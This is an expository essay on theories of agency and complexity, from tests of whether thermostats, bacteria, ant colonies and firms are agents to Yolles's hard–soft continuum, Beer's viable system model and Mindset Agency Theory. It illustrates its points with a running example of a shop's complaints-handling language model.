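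In the bacterium *E. coli*, chemical signals summarise a great deal of molecular detail and control the motors that turn its flagella, the filaments it swims with. The summary can also support a kind of anticipation. When the temperature rises, *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration, as if expecting oxygen to run low. Horibe and Suzuki call the difference between the anticipated and actual states the internal gap, and suggest that living systems use it to correct themselves.

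Horibe and Suzuki require an agent to have the loop and to generate its own goals. Deep learning systems have both halves of the loop, since they compress data into internal variables that shape later outputs, but they fail the second requirement because engineers chose their objectives. Horibe and Suzuki also exclude the Watt governor because it regulates a steam engine by direct physical coupling, without compressing any information. Its spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve.

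This second requirement is harder to defend than the first. If an evolved system and a designed one had identical workings, they would behave identically, but only the evolved one might count as an agent. The requirement may matter for deciding whose goals a system serves, but it adds little to predictions of what the system will do. Another difficulty is practical, because Horibe and Suzuki suggest detecting real internal summaries partly with effective information, and comparisons of that measure across scales are disputed.

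### The four cases compared

Kenton and colleagues discussed the thermostat and the firm. Barandiaran and colleagues discussed the bacterium, as did Horibe and Suzuki. The other verdicts below extend their reasoning to cases they did not examine.

| | Do goals predict it well? | Does it maintain itself by its own norms? | Would its policy change if its actions had different effects? | Does it have the loop and goals of its own? |
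|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but the mechanism predicts it equally well | No | Not without its designers | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, in a narrow range of situations | Yes | Probably not without its lineage | Yes, minimally |
| Ant colony | Yes | Probably | Depends on whether the trail is part of it | Probably |
| Firm | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if it learns of the change | Unclear |

The bacterium is the clearest case of agency on the organisational criteria, but it probably fails the causal test. If an experimenter rewired its motors so that the signal for swimming straight made it tumble, a single bacterium would presumably keep sending the same signals, though its descendants might evolve a different response. Horibe and Suzuki cite an experiment in which populations of *E. coli* weakened the link between heat and respiration after the experimenters reversed the usual relation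 between temperature and oxygen. That experiment is good evidence that a lineage adapts, but not that a single bacterium does. Natural selection shapes the bacterium's response, as the designers shaped the thermostat's.

An ant colony passes the organisational test fairly easily. Foragers feed the larvae, the larvae grow into workers, and each process would stop without the others. The result of the causal test depends on whether the scent trail counts as part of the colony. If it does, the colony changes its own rule for where to send ants when a food heap runs out. If the trail is part of the environment, the ants are following a fixed rule about scent, and only the input to that rule has changed.

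The firm is almost the reverse of the bacterium. Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets its price to maximise profit as a model agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. It is less clear that a firm maintains itself. Its processes do support one another, since sales pay wages and staff make sales, but Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent's regulation cannot come from "a kind of central controller". A shop whose owner makes every decision would probably fail this condition, while one that adjusts through the dealings of many staff might pass. Horibe and Suzuki's criteria are similarly hard to apply. A budget summarises the firm's activity and constrains its staff, but the owners may have chosen the goal it serves.

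According to *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, the ordinary notion of an agent implies at least an individual and a capacity for action. Firms plainly act, but it is harder to establish that a firm is one individual, and the causal test is weakest on this point. When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a person and a robot with the same goal, it wrongly merged them into one agent. The method could likewise mistake a firm's staff for one agent when they merely all want the firm to make money.

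### Where to draw the boundary

Abel and colleagues argue that this problem is unavoidable. They hold that any verdict on agency depends on a "reference frame" of four choices: where the system ends, which variables identify the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. The 2009 conditions were meant not to depend on an observer, but Tomczyk describes a counterexample from the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins. If an observer treats the mother cat and her kittens as one system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside that system, and the family meets all three conditions.

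Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in their own method. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the method will label the mouse's position as its goal. They also analyse a learning program with one component that acts and another that estimates how good each action is. A detailed model of the program contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and they regard both models as accurate. This result is useful for theories of nested agency because it means that finding an agent at one level does not rule out agents at another.

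Whether something counts as an agent can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but anyone who states the frame can measure it. Similarly, once an experimenter has chosen the variables, experiments determine the answer. Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that people know how to measure and change, and Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. The comparison with speed is limited because physicists can convert speeds between frames exactly, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically.

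In the shop, an investigator could draw the boundary around either the language model or the whole complaints team, then imagine that customers began giving low ratings even after refunds. A team pursuing high ratings would rewrite the model's prompts. If the model still had its old prompts and nobody told it about the ratings, it would probably keep issuing refunds.

### Does AI research need agents?

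In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue that the concept of an agent may be holding back AI research. They distinguish "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves and are so far only biological, from "agentic" systems, such as programs built around language models, which give an impression of agency. They call ordinary tools "non-agentic". They object that definitions of "agent" conflict, that broad ones include thermostats and even soap bubbles, and that many rely on qualities nobody can measure well. In their view, words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to a mathematical description of a neural network and may encourage engineers to build imitations of human minds. They would prefer research on the dynamics of whole systems, on models of the world, and on materials that compute through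 their physical properties.

The four test cases support their complaint about definitions, but their case for abandoning the notion of an agent is weaker. They found a persistent gap between theoretical criticism and practical work in the AI literature. This is evidence about what researchers write, and it does not show that agent-free designs work better. The phrase "wants high ratings" also adds nothing to the mathematics of a network, but that is no reason to drop it if it predicts what the complaints team will do after the shop replaces the network.

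Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest a milder remedy, which is to treat agency as a matter of degree. They describe a system by how far it has each of seven capacities: representing its surroundings and itself, pursuing goals, estimating the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has these capacities only to a small degree, but they see little reason to deny that it is an agent. They also note that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. With this approach, an investigator can record that a firm plans further ahead than an ant colony without first settling whether either is a "genuine" agent. The approach cannot resolve the dispute over designed goals, because Chai and Railton allow an agent's goals to come from outside, and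 Horibe and Suzuki do not.

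## Yolles's complexity continuum: hard and soft theories

Yolles, who worked at Liverpool John Moores University, ranked theories, whereas Chai and Railton described systems by how much agency they have. His complexity continuum runs from hard theories, which treat agents as objects with only measurable attributes, to soft theories, which treat agents as subjects who also have attributes such as trust and purpose. The shop itself has no place on the continuum, but a spreadsheet model of its refunds would be near the hard end, and a study of what its staff think they are doing would be nearer the soft end.

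*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) advises that a definition of "system" should set out how people idealise and represent the world, without claiming that the world is made up of systems. Yolles's continuum is consistent with this advice because it orders theories rather than systems.

Yolles presented the continuum in two papers that appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2019. *The complexity continuum, Part 1* (Yolles, 2018) defines the terms and places the main theories on the continuum. *The complexity continuum, part 2* (Yolles, 2018) links the continuum to philosophical positions and, according to its abstract, uses Yolles's own theory of agency to compare the theories. Yolles described Part 1 as a theory-building paper that does not address validity, so evidence for or against its claims has to come from elsewhere.

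### Objects and subjects

In a hard theory, agents have only tangible attributes, such as height, weight or money, which an observer can measure directly. Hard theorists often write in mathematics or logic. This lets them prove that a theory is consistent, but Yolles thought that formal languages often cannot express real situations well enough to be useful. In a soft theory, agents also have intangible attributes, such as loyalty, commitment or consciousness, which nobody can measure directly. Soft theorists mostly write in ordinary language, so their arguments tend to be less precise and harder to verify.

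Yolles defined a theory's softness as the "density" of the intangibles that matter to it, relative to a standard he did not name. He did not explain how to count intangibles, and elsewhere he tied softness to how important cognition is in the theory. These definitions can lead to different rankings. Suppose one theory explains the shop's refunds with four factors, two of them intangible, and another uses twenty, five of them intangible. The first is softer by proportion (50% against 25%), but the second is softer by number (five against two). If customers' trust accounts for nearly all of the second theory's explanation, that theory may be softer by importance too. The continuum can therefore distinguish very hard theories from very soft ones, but it cannot reliably rank those in between.

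The line between tangible and intangible is also unclear. Yolles's list of intangibles includes natural resources and the gap between rich and poor, though foresters measure timber and economists measure income inequality. The list also includes personality, which psychologists measure indirectly with questionnaires, much as people measure temperature indirectly by the length of a column of mercury.

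### Where the theories sit

Yolles put Holland's theory at the hard end, along with Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping a changing system within set limits. He used the term "viable systems theories" for the softer theories of how systems survive by adapting, which do not include Aubin's theory despite its name.

Other theories mix hard and soft elements. Yolles distinguished a theory's substructure, its core propositions, from its superstructure, the propositions that enrich that core. The management theorist Stafford Beer began with a hard core, and his later viable system model added intangibles such as consciousness and spirit. The systems theorist Eric Schwarz built a hard core partly from Maturana and Varela's idea of autopoiesis, then added consciousness. Yolles developed his agency theory from Schwarz's work. He put humanism, which describes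 people as consciously striving to realise their potential, at the soft extreme.

Holland's place at the hard end is open to question, because his agents have something like an inner life. He called an agent's list of current signals its internal state. Its rules resemble beliefs, since he described them as "tentative hypotheses about the agent's environment", including other agents. Yolles could reply that these hypotheses are still tangible, because a programmer can print them out. But then Holland's theory is hard because a programmer can read everything in a simulation, and the same hypotheses would count as intangible if they were in a person's head.

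### Restricted and general complexity

Yolles combined his continuum with a distinction from the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin. In his 2005 lecture *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, Morin used "restricted complexity" for research on systems that are visibly complex because they contain many interdependent processes with feedback. Researchers who take this approach build models and look for laws. Morin valued the models but thought the search for laws preserved the assumptions of classical science.

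"General" complexity, in Morin's sense, applies to every system and concerns how people organise knowledge. It requires an investigator to move back and forth between the parts and the whole, and to include the observer in the account. Morin stressed that a whole can be less than the sum of its parts as well as more. Every cell in a body carries the full set of genes, for example, but the body's organisation keeps most of them inactive. He also argued that economics, though the most mathematical social science, predicts poorly because economists isolate the economy from its social and historical setting.

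Morin's distinction is about what researchers are trying to do, while Yolles's is about how they describe agents. The two often coincide, but not in the work of Ilya Prigogine, a chemist who studied how order can arise in systems far from equilibrium. Yolles classed this work as general because Prigogine went beyond his equations to a broad account of order and self-organisation, but also as hard because the people in that account have no intangible properties.

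| Theory | Position on the continuum | Morin's distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Holland's complex adaptive systems | Hard | Restricted |
| Aubin's viability theory | Hard | Restricted |
| Prigogine's theory of self-organisation | Hard | General |
| Beer's cybernetics and viable system model | Hard core, soft additions | General |
| Yolles's agency theory | Soft, with some hard parts | General |
| Humanism | Softest | General |

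Morin's lecture never mentions Prigogine, so it is not the source of the label "general" for him. Yolles cites Morin as saying that Prigogine's theory concerns "superficial or illusory" appearances, but in the lecture those words describe how classical science dismissed complexity. A more likely source of the label is Malaina's *Two complexities* (2015), which listed Prigogine under general complexity and Holland under restricted.

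Malaina wanted to join the two approaches because Morin's account of complexity, built on order, disorder, interaction and organisation, leaves out agents, while Holland's tradition leaves out the observer. Malaina's example was a computer model by Christopher Langton in which a simulated ant, following simple rules on a grid, eventually builds a repeating "highway". Malaina argued that the pattern is a highway only for someone who picks it out of the background. This is true, but the observer contributes little, because anyone who runs the program gets the same repeating pattern.

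### Tracing causes

Yolles thought that hard and soft theories also differ in causal attribution, the identification of who or what was responsible for an outcome. He quoted Ruitenbeek and Cartier, who argued that in a complex system it is virtually impossible to say that a particular policy kept the system going. Yolles concluded that giving up causal attribution is "central to hard theory", including Holland's. Soft theories, in his view, come with methods of inquiry that can trace an outcome to several causes.

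Yolles was wrong to say that Holland's theory abandons the attempt to assign credit. To explain this supposed gap in hard theory, he quoted a passage from Holland's 2006 paper on why credit assignment is difficult. But Holland described the difficulty because he had a procedure for dealing with it, the bucket brigade, which he set out three pages later. In this procedure, rules pass credit back to the rules that helped activate them. Holland also wanted human institutions to assign credit better. He recommended rewarding the early, costly work that makes later successes possible in science and business, and he hoped for accounting methods that would give firms immediate credit for exploratory research.

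A narrower version of his claim holds. The bucket brigade gives credit to rules inside one agent, but it does not show an outside investigator which agent or policy produced a result in the whole system. Holland admitted that no theory shows where to find "lever points", places where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect, as a vaccine does in the immune system. Credit in Holland's sense also differs from causal influence. If two rules send the same signal, both count as suppliers of the next rule, even if either alone would have activated it.

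Soft theories probably do no better, because Yolles offers no way to discover that a soft attribution is mistaken. Interviewers at the shop might learn that the manager blames the language model and the engineer blames the ratings target. Both are useful hypotheses, but the interviewers could not tell from these answers which is right. Someone with a hard simulation of the shop could remove the ratings target, rerun it and see whether refunds still climbed. This would establish causes only inside the simulation, and a poor simulation could easily mislead. It would still be a test of the hypotheses, and the interviews would help mainly by suggesting what the simulation should include.

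### Meso rules

Shared rules may make a system's behaviour partly predictable even if nobody can derive that behaviour from the system's individual members. Yolles called these meso rules. They arise from the interactions of individuals (the micro level) and steer the whole (the macro level). He took the idea from evolutionary economics, where *Micro–meso–macro* (Dopfer, Foster and Potts, 2004) defines it more precisely.

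Dopfer and colleagues define a meso unit as a rule together with all the people or organisations that carry it out. "Meso" here does not mean medium-sized. Micro analysis covers how one carrier learns and uses the rule, and macro analysis covers how whole meso units fit together. They argue that economists cannot add up individual behaviour to get the behaviour of the economy in the way they add up individual incomes to get a national total.

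A rule goes through up to three phases. In the first, someone invents the rule and tries it, which disturbs the existing order. In the second, others adopt it and adapt it to their own circumstances, and competing variants appear. In the third, the surviving version becomes routine, and people maintain it through habit, training or law. Most rules, like fashions, disappear before the third phase. Even established rules can disappear, as those behind horse transport did after powered vehicles arrived.

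In the shop, one customer might discover that an angry message brings a refund. She tells her friends, some of whom find that threatening a bad review works even better, and after a year many customers routinely complain angrily. The meso unit is the rule "complain angrily to get a refund" plus everyone who uses it. At the macro level, this rule fits with the complaints team's rule of keeping ratings high, and the two sustain each other.

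This version of the idea can lead to predictions because an investigator can count the carriers. Dopfer and colleagues mention logistic diffusion, an S-shaped curve in which adoption speeds up at first and slows as the remaining candidates run out. If the angry-message rule is behind the refunds, the refunds should roughly follow such a curve, and customers who have never heard of the trick should not show the same change. In *Why evolutionary realism underpins evolutionary economic analysis and theory*, Dopfer and Potts (2010) replied that one critic of the framework, Jochen Runde, had misunderstood both "meso" and "generic", their word for rules that many carriers share.

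Yolles used the term more loosely, for any principles, laws or shared rules that govern a system. One of his examples comes from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who contrasted "Sensate" cultures, which value material things and the evidence of the senses, with "Ideational" ones, which value ideas and inner experience. According to Yolles, whichever culture dominates becomes the basis of a meso rule that directs the whole society. If the only evidence of a materialist culture is that people behave materialistically, the rule merely restates their behaviour. Researchers could use the rule to make a prediction by first measuring people's values, for example in a survey, and then forecasting a change in behaviour.

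Yolles used "prediction" to mean what he called "anticipation", the identification of future behaviour, noting that "prediction" in the strict sense is usually restricted to hard theory. In Part 1 he argued that meso rules that take account of consciousness and intention are more likely to explain deliberate behaviour. But according to the abstract of Part 2, hard and softer theories are equivalent in anticipating behaviour through a regulatory framework at the meso level. If this means that they anticipate behaviour equally well, the extra intangibles in a soft theory must have some other use, perhaps making the behaviour easier to understand or suggesting interventions.

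### Bots and the Brexit vote

Yolles illustrated meso rules mainly with political campaigning on social media. He argued that when many bots (programs that post automatically) populate a platform, the rules they follow can become shared rules that influence human users. He also cited microtargeting, the practice of sending tailored messages to small groups. In his account, the Vote Leave campaign in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union psychologically profiled susceptible voters and sent them hidden messages. He concluded that this may have changed the result.

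His evidence was thin even in 2018. It consisted largely of newspaper and magazine articles, and one he cited for the profiling was dated 16 June 2016, a week before the vote. He also complained that sceptics had produced no evidence that the microtargeting was ineffective, but the burden of proof lies with those who claim it worked.

Better evidence about the use of data came two years later, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reported to Parliament on an investigation that began in 2017. Some had suspected that referendum campaigners used Facebook data obtained by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that built personality profiles of voters. The ICO found that the firm's only involvement in the referendum was some early work on UK Independence Party membership data. The Facebook data the firm had bought covered registered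 voters in the United States, so nobody could have used it in the referendum.

Vote Leave used a common commercial kind of microtargeting for its advertising. It gave personal data to AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm, which used Facebook's standard tools to find "lookalike audiences", meaning users who resembled the people in the data. The ICO also understood that AggregateIQ sometimes sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed. The letter contains no finding that Vote Leave profiled voters' personalities. It also casts doubt on how well such profiling worked elsewhere, since Cambridge Analytica's models were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and some of its own staff were sceptical of them.

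Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the ICO's letter was limited in scope and that supporters of Brexit had wrongly presented it as clearing the Leave campaigns. According to the article, informed investigators had never alleged a link between those campaigns and Cambridge Analytica. The objection about scope is fair, since the letter does not discuss bots or estimate whether any advertisement changed a vote. The letter provides evidence of targeting but no support for Yolles's claim about psychological profiling, and it leaves open whether the targeting affected the result.

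Even with better evidence, microtargeting would be a poor example of a meso rule. Yolles's meso rules arise from interactions between individuals, but campaign staff design advertisements centrally and send them out. Bots fit better because many copies of a program carry the same rule, though a programmer usually wrote it. A better example would be a slogan or a way of arguing that voters picked up from one another and changed as they passed it on. Researchers could track its spread and check whether people who adopted it voted differently from similar people who had not.

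### Harmony and critical realism

Yolles called a balanced combination of hard and soft approaches "harmony", which he distinguished from the personality trait of the same name in another of his theories. He again drew on Sorokin to argue for it. Yolles associated the Sensate outlook with positivism, the view that knowledge comes from observing facts that exist independently of the observer. He associated the Ideational outlook with constructivism, the view that people construct reality from their perceptions, so there may be as many realities as observers. Sorokin thought the two kinds of culture could occasionally balance and support each other, as when people use ideas for material benefit. Yolles reasoned that hard and soft theories could do the same.

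This is only an analogy, because a balance between cultures does not show that two theories with different assumptions are compatible. But researchers often combine methods without relying on Sorokin, and Yolles planned to use mixed-methods research as an illustration in Part 2. At the shop, an investigator could count refunds by month and then interview the staff about the months when refunds jumped.

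In the abstract of Part 2, Yolles adds critical realism as a "fifth philosophical position" that represents harmony. Critical realism, associated with Roy Bhaskar, holds that the world has real structures and causes independent of anyone's opinion, but that people know them only through fallible theories. Yolles uses it to relate an agent's external world to its internal one. He presents his agency theory as an example, because it can be used to describe an agent's outward behaviour in hard terms and also to look for causes in the agent's culture, thoughts and feelings. In economics, *Towards an Enriched Research Approach to Evolutionary Economics* (2025) also combines micro, meso and macro with critical realism.

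Critical realism gives a reason to look for internal causes, but it doesn't help an investigator tell real ones from imagined ones. The claim that the manager's anxiety drives the refunds still needs a test, such as checking whether refunds fall when the manager has less reason to be anxious.

### Two descriptions of one language model

The best defence of the continuum is that it helps people see what a model leaves out and which questions to ask about it. They need to know only roughly where the model falls on the continuum, so they don't have to measure density. A hard model of the complaints team that contains only messages, refunds and ratings cannot represent a manager who has changed her mind about what the ratings are for but not yet acted on the change. A soft account of her intentions may contain no figures for predicting next month's refunds.

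Yolles does not apply the continuum to language models in Part 1, so this illustration is not his. Suppose two engineers study the model that answers the shop's customer complaints. The first describes only its behaviour, reporting that it grants a refund for 80% of messages that contain insults and 30% of those that do not. The second ascribes beliefs and goals to it, saying that it judges how upset customers are and refunds the upset ones to calm them.

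The first description belongs at the hard end, because its only variables are words and refunds. The second is softer, because "judges" and "tries" refer to states that the engineer has not measured. Both describe the same language model, so the model itself has no position on the continuum.

The descriptions also lead to different predictions. The engineers could test these by sending the model a coldly polite letter from a furious customer and a cheerful message that quotes an insult as a joke.

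| Test message | Behavioural description | Belief-ascribing description |
|---|---|---|
| Furious but polite | Refund in about 30% of cases | Refund likely |
| Cheerful, quotes an insult | Refund in about 80% of cases | Refund unlikely |

If the results match the right-hand column, ascribing beliefs has improved prediction. The first engineer could repair the behavioural description by adding more word patterns, and with enough of them it might predict equally well. The softer description would still have the advantage Bennett's unity condition requires, because it would cover in one sentence what the behavioural description needed a long list to cover.

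If researchers found a reliable way to read the model's estimate of a customer's mood from the numbers inside the network, that estimate would become a tangible attribute. The softer description would then move towards the hard end of the continuum, even though its wording and the language model had stayed the same.

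## Viable systems and Yolles's theory of agency

Yolles's own theory is near the soft end of his continuum, but it grew out of cybernetics, a much harder tradition that studies control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. One basic result of cybernetics gives the number of responses a regulator needs.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Variety is the number of different states something can be in. When a regulator has fewer responses than there are disturbances, the law limits how steady the regulator can keep a result.

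Suppose the night air cools a greenhouse by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 8, which makes nine possible disturbances. The heater has three settings, which add 0, 3 or 6 degrees.

| Cooling overnight | Best heater setting | Change in temperature by morning |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 degrees | 0 | 0, −1 or −2 |
| 3, 4 or 5 degrees | +3 | 0, −1 or −2 |
| 6, 7 or 8 degrees | +6 | 0, −1 or −2 |

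The heater reduces nine possible temperatures to three, and no other way of choosing the settings would leave fewer. With the heater fixed at one setting, nine different nights produce nine different temperatures, so a single setting can bring only one kind of night to any given temperature. Three settings can bring at most three kinds of night to it. Nine kinds of night therefore need at least three temperatures:

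number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The gardener would need nine settings, or insulation that kept the cold out, to hold the greenhouse at exactly one temperature. A complaints form with six tick boxes works like insulation. It reduces thousands of different messages to six kinds, which a small team can handle, but the team may treat an unusual complaint as an ordinary one.

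Meeting the law's minimum does not guarantee success. Nine settings are no use to a gardener who doesn't know how cold the night will be. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby added that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. In the greenhouse, the model is just the table's pairing of nights with settings.

### Beer's five functions

Stafford Beer applied these ideas to management. A head office has far fewer possible responses than a large firm has problems, so the firm's parts must solve most of their problems themselves. Beer asked what else a system needs to be viable, that is, to keep itself going by adapting to a changing environment. His viable system model has five functions, which Yolles describes in *Metacybernetics* (2021).

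The first function, operations, is the work the system exists to do. Coordination prevents conflicts between the operating units. Integration divides resources among the units, carries out policy and monitors results, with help from an audit channel that checks what the units report. The fourth function, which Yolles labels "futures", gathers information about the outside world and makes plans. Policy sets the system's purpose and balances present needs against future ones.

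The last four make up the metasystem, which coordinates, regulates and steers the operations, although Yolles notes some uncertainty about whether coordination belongs there. These functions don't need separate departments, and the owner of a small shop might perform all four.

Much of the model describes exchanges between the functions. Operating units send results to integration and receive budgets and instructions in return. They use coordination to share details that affect each other's work, such as who needs which room and when. The planners propose changes, the people running current operations reply with what the system has the resources to do, and those responsible for policy decide when the two groups disagree.

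Beer also held that every viable system contains viable systems and sits inside a larger one. This is recursion, the repeated use of one pattern at successive levels. Simon's hierarchies also have subsystems within subsystems, but Beer made the stronger claim that the same five functions recur at every level. Yolles gives the illustrative example of a university that needs to survive competition, with its faculties at the next level down and their departments below that.

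| Function | University | Science faculty | Physics department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Faculties | Departments | Courses and research groups |
| Coordination | Shared term dates and room bookings | Timetable without clashes between departments | Rota for the teaching laboratory |
| Integration, with audit | Divides the budget, inspects faculties | Divides posts, samples exam papers | Assigns teaching, double-marks some scripts |
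| Futures | Studies demand for degrees | Follows research funding | Looks for new methods and topics |
| Policy | Decides what kind of university to be | Decides which sciences to support | Decides which physics to specialise in |

The model uses recursion to satisfy Ashby's law. Suppose 20,000 students each have one problem a term. If the departments solve 95% of these, 1,000 reach the faculties, and if the faculties solve 90% of those, 100 reach the centre. A vice-chancellor's office might manage 100 problems, but not 20,000.

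The same arrangement determines who should respond to a change. If applications to study physics fall by a third, the physics department should notice first and might move some staff to teaching engineers. The faculty, which might move posts to biology, needs to act only if the department cannot absorb the loss. The university needs to act only if the faculty cannot cope either, or if somebody asks whether the university should teach physics at all.

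Beer's model is most useful as a checklist. In the online shop with the runaway refunds, the complaints team reports its ratings to the manager, but nobody compares its decisions with the accounts. An investigator using the model would look for a missing audit channel and predict that adding one would slow the refunds, which the shop could test.

Beer's general claim, that the five functions are necessary and sufficient for viability, is harder to test. A firm that survived for decades without any planning should count against it, but his defenders could always find someone in the firm who occasionally thought about the future and call that planning. To test the claim, investigators would have to decide in advance what counts as performing each function, then check whether organisations that lack one fail more often.

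### From interacting agents to an agency

Beer started with an organisation that already had managers, whereas Yolles wanted to explain where regulation comes from and started with a population of interacting agents. How one agent affects another depends largely on the relationship between them. As interactions repeat, some relationships become general and may turn into shared rules, which he called meso rules in earlier papers. These rules then limit what the agents do to one another.

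Yolles calls the whole system "an agency". It has a population of agents, regulates them and acts only through them. He wrote that "agents create effects while agencies are caused to make effects". An agent may itself be an agency with agents of its own, so a department can be an agent within a university and an agency whose agents are its staff.

In the shop's early days, for example, each clerk might decide on refunds separately. Clerks who refuse small claims get into long arguments with customers, and their colleagues have to take over their other work. After a few months, everyone refunds claims under £20 without question, and new clerks learn to do the same. It is now reasonable to say that the shop refunds small claims, although only clerks issue the refunds. A clerk who refuses a small claim is breaking a rule, even though nobody designed it.

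This account is weakest in explaining how relationships become rules. Yolles wrote only that regulatory processes "may" develop, without specifying how many agents must share a relationship or for how long. He also offers no counterpart to Holland's bucket brigade. One can use his account to describe how the £20 rule arose, but one could not have used it to predict the amount or even that a rule would form.

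### System and metasystem

Yolles kept Beer's division between a system and its metasystem but changed what it means. In his version, the system is the material part, where agents act on things and on each other. The metasystem is "virtual", a set of regulating functions that nobody can observe directly. He therefore argued that Beer's futures function cannot link to the environment directly, but only through the managers who take part in that function.

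The metasystem also contains the agency's internal picture of its surroundings, which Yolles calls an ideate. To explain how an ideate forms, he used two terms from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children learn. In assimilation, the agency takes in an observation by coding it into categories. In accommodation, the information becomes part of the ideate and changes the agency. The shop assimilates an angry message when it files it under "delivery problem". It accommodates if staff later realise that many angry customers have nothing wrong with their orders, add a category for them and start asking for photographs of damaged goods.

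An agency survives if its ideate is similar enough to the world for it to choose suitable responses. This is close to Conant and Ashby's point about models. Yolles also cites Max Boisot and Bill McKelvey's "law of requisite complexity", under which a system's internal complexity must match the complexity it faces. This law is much less precise than Ashby's, because an investigator can count heater settings but has no agreed way to measure complexity.

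### Self-creation and the cybernetic orders

A metasystem that can only choose among existing responses will fail when it needs a new one. Schwarz therefore added a third layer to the system and metasystem. This layer contains learning processes that can change the metasystem. He called these processes autogenesis, or self-creation. Yolles defines orders of cybernetics by the number of layers.

| Order | What regulates the system | Example in the shop |
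|---|---|---|
| First | Something outside it | The law requires refunds for faulty goods |
| Second | Its own metasystem, with a fixed set of responses | Staff choose by their own rules whether to refund, replace or refuse |
| Third | A further layer that can change the metasystem | The shop decides that it should reduce waste, and starts offering repairs |

In Yolles's model of a social system, the top layer is culture. Below it is a "normative personality", the shared ways of thinking that emerge from people's dealings with one another, and below that are the operations. Information can get lost or distorted between layers. For example, if a shop's managers ignored every suggestion about repairs, the shop would behave like a second-order system even though some of its staff were learning.

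Yolles calls the addition of layers horizontal recursion. Vertical recursion is Beer's method of uncovering hidden detail by looking inside a unit for smaller units with the same structure. An investigator using vertical recursion to trace the refunds would look at the shop, then the complaints team, then the language model and its scaffold. An investigator using horizontal recursion would ask which rule produced the refunds, then what produced the rule. Yolles connects horizontal recursion with stability, meaning a lasting fit between the ideate and the world.

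The distinction is useful because the two searches can lead to different repairs. Looking downward might reveal a badly worded prompt, while looking at what produces the rules might reveal that the manager's bonus depends on ratings. In that case, the team would probably write another generous prompt after someone fixed the first.

Layers could be added indefinitely. In 2021 Yolles suggested a fourth order based on "autogenetesis", or self-origin, but thought it highly unlikely that many people would consider anything above the third. He wrote that going further would require detailed and convincing arguments.

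### Five traits and a diagnosis of ASEAN

Yolles and Gerhard Fink developed Mindset Agency Theory to compare real organisations. It describes an agency's character by its position on several scales. The basic version has five, which they call formative traits.

| Trait | One pole | Other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Sensate: material values | Ideational: values ideas |
| Cognitive | Intellectual autonomy: people follow their own ideas | Embeddedness: people follow the group and its traditions |
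| Figurative | Mastery: people try to change the world | Harmony: people try to fit in with it |
| Operative | Hierarchy: people accept unequal power | Egalitarianism: people cooperate as equals |
| Social | Dramatism: attention to particular relationships | Patternism: attention to the overall pattern of relationships |

The cultural scale comes from Sorokin, and the middle three draw on cross-cultural surveys of values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A mindset is a combination of positions on these scales. Traits can conflict, for instance if an organisation's culture favours shared ideals while its members bargain for material advantage. Yolles expects such conflicts to make an agency's behaviour incoherent.

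*Diagnosing ASEAN* (2023), a two-part preprint, applies the theory to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, treating it as a complex adaptive system whose agents are the member states. The first part adds the sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies's distinction between *Gemeinschaft*, a community held together by shared values, and *Gesellschaft*, an association based on calculated self-interest. The second part assesses the association qualitatively and concludes that it is "an inherently incoherent organisation".

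That diagnosis may well be right, since the association's stated values include both the protection of human rights and non-interference in members' affairs, which can easily conflict. But the study is a weak test of the theory, because the researchers chose the association for "the inherent paradoxes that plague its operations", so its incoherence was already known and not predicted by the theory. The researchers also concede that Tönnies's distinction is "Western-centric" and fits badly with Asian societies in which status depends on birth and family.

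A better test would need several regional organisations and raters who did not know how well each one worked. The raters would score the traits from documents and interviews, and other researchers would separately measure how often members carried out joint decisions. It would count against the theory if members of organisations with conflicting traits carried out joint decisions at least as often as members of the others.

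### Cogitor5

Yolles has since extended the theory to physical devices with Alessandro Chiolerio, a researcher at the Italian Institute of Technology. Chiolerio had worked on COgITOR, a European project to develop a liquid robot. The robot would consist of tiny particles suspended in a fluid inside a soft artificial skin. Cogitor5 is a theoretical extension of that design to five cybernetic orders, intended as a guide for networks of connected devices.

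The preprint *Quantum-Informed Cybernetics for Collective Intelligence in IoT Systems* (2025) describes agency as "an avatar of a complex adaptive system". In this account, interactions among the agents produce a structured set of characteristics that represents the whole. The phrase does not make clear whether the avatar causes what the agents do or is a convenient description of it. The preprint adds that the fifth-order model "operates at a conceptual level".

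Yolles and Chiolerio (2025) added a simulation in the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title two months later. The simulation runs on an ordinary computer and uses no liquid. They cite laboratory work on separate abilities that such liquids might have, including pressure sensing, computation and energy harvesting, but report no experiment on a complete Cogitor5 device.

It models an electricity grid in which demand jumps and some nodes fail. In the comparison system, every node follows the same rules and adjusts its output using local readings and messages from its neighbours. Cogitor5 adds four layers of control above the nodes:

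- The second layer remembers recent states and adjusts each node's behaviour.
- The third watches limits such as voltage and can disconnect part of the grid so that it runs alone.
- The fourth gives nodes new roles after a serious fault, such as using storage to replace a failed generator.
- The fifth compresses the state of the whole grid into a short signal and broadcasts it to every node.

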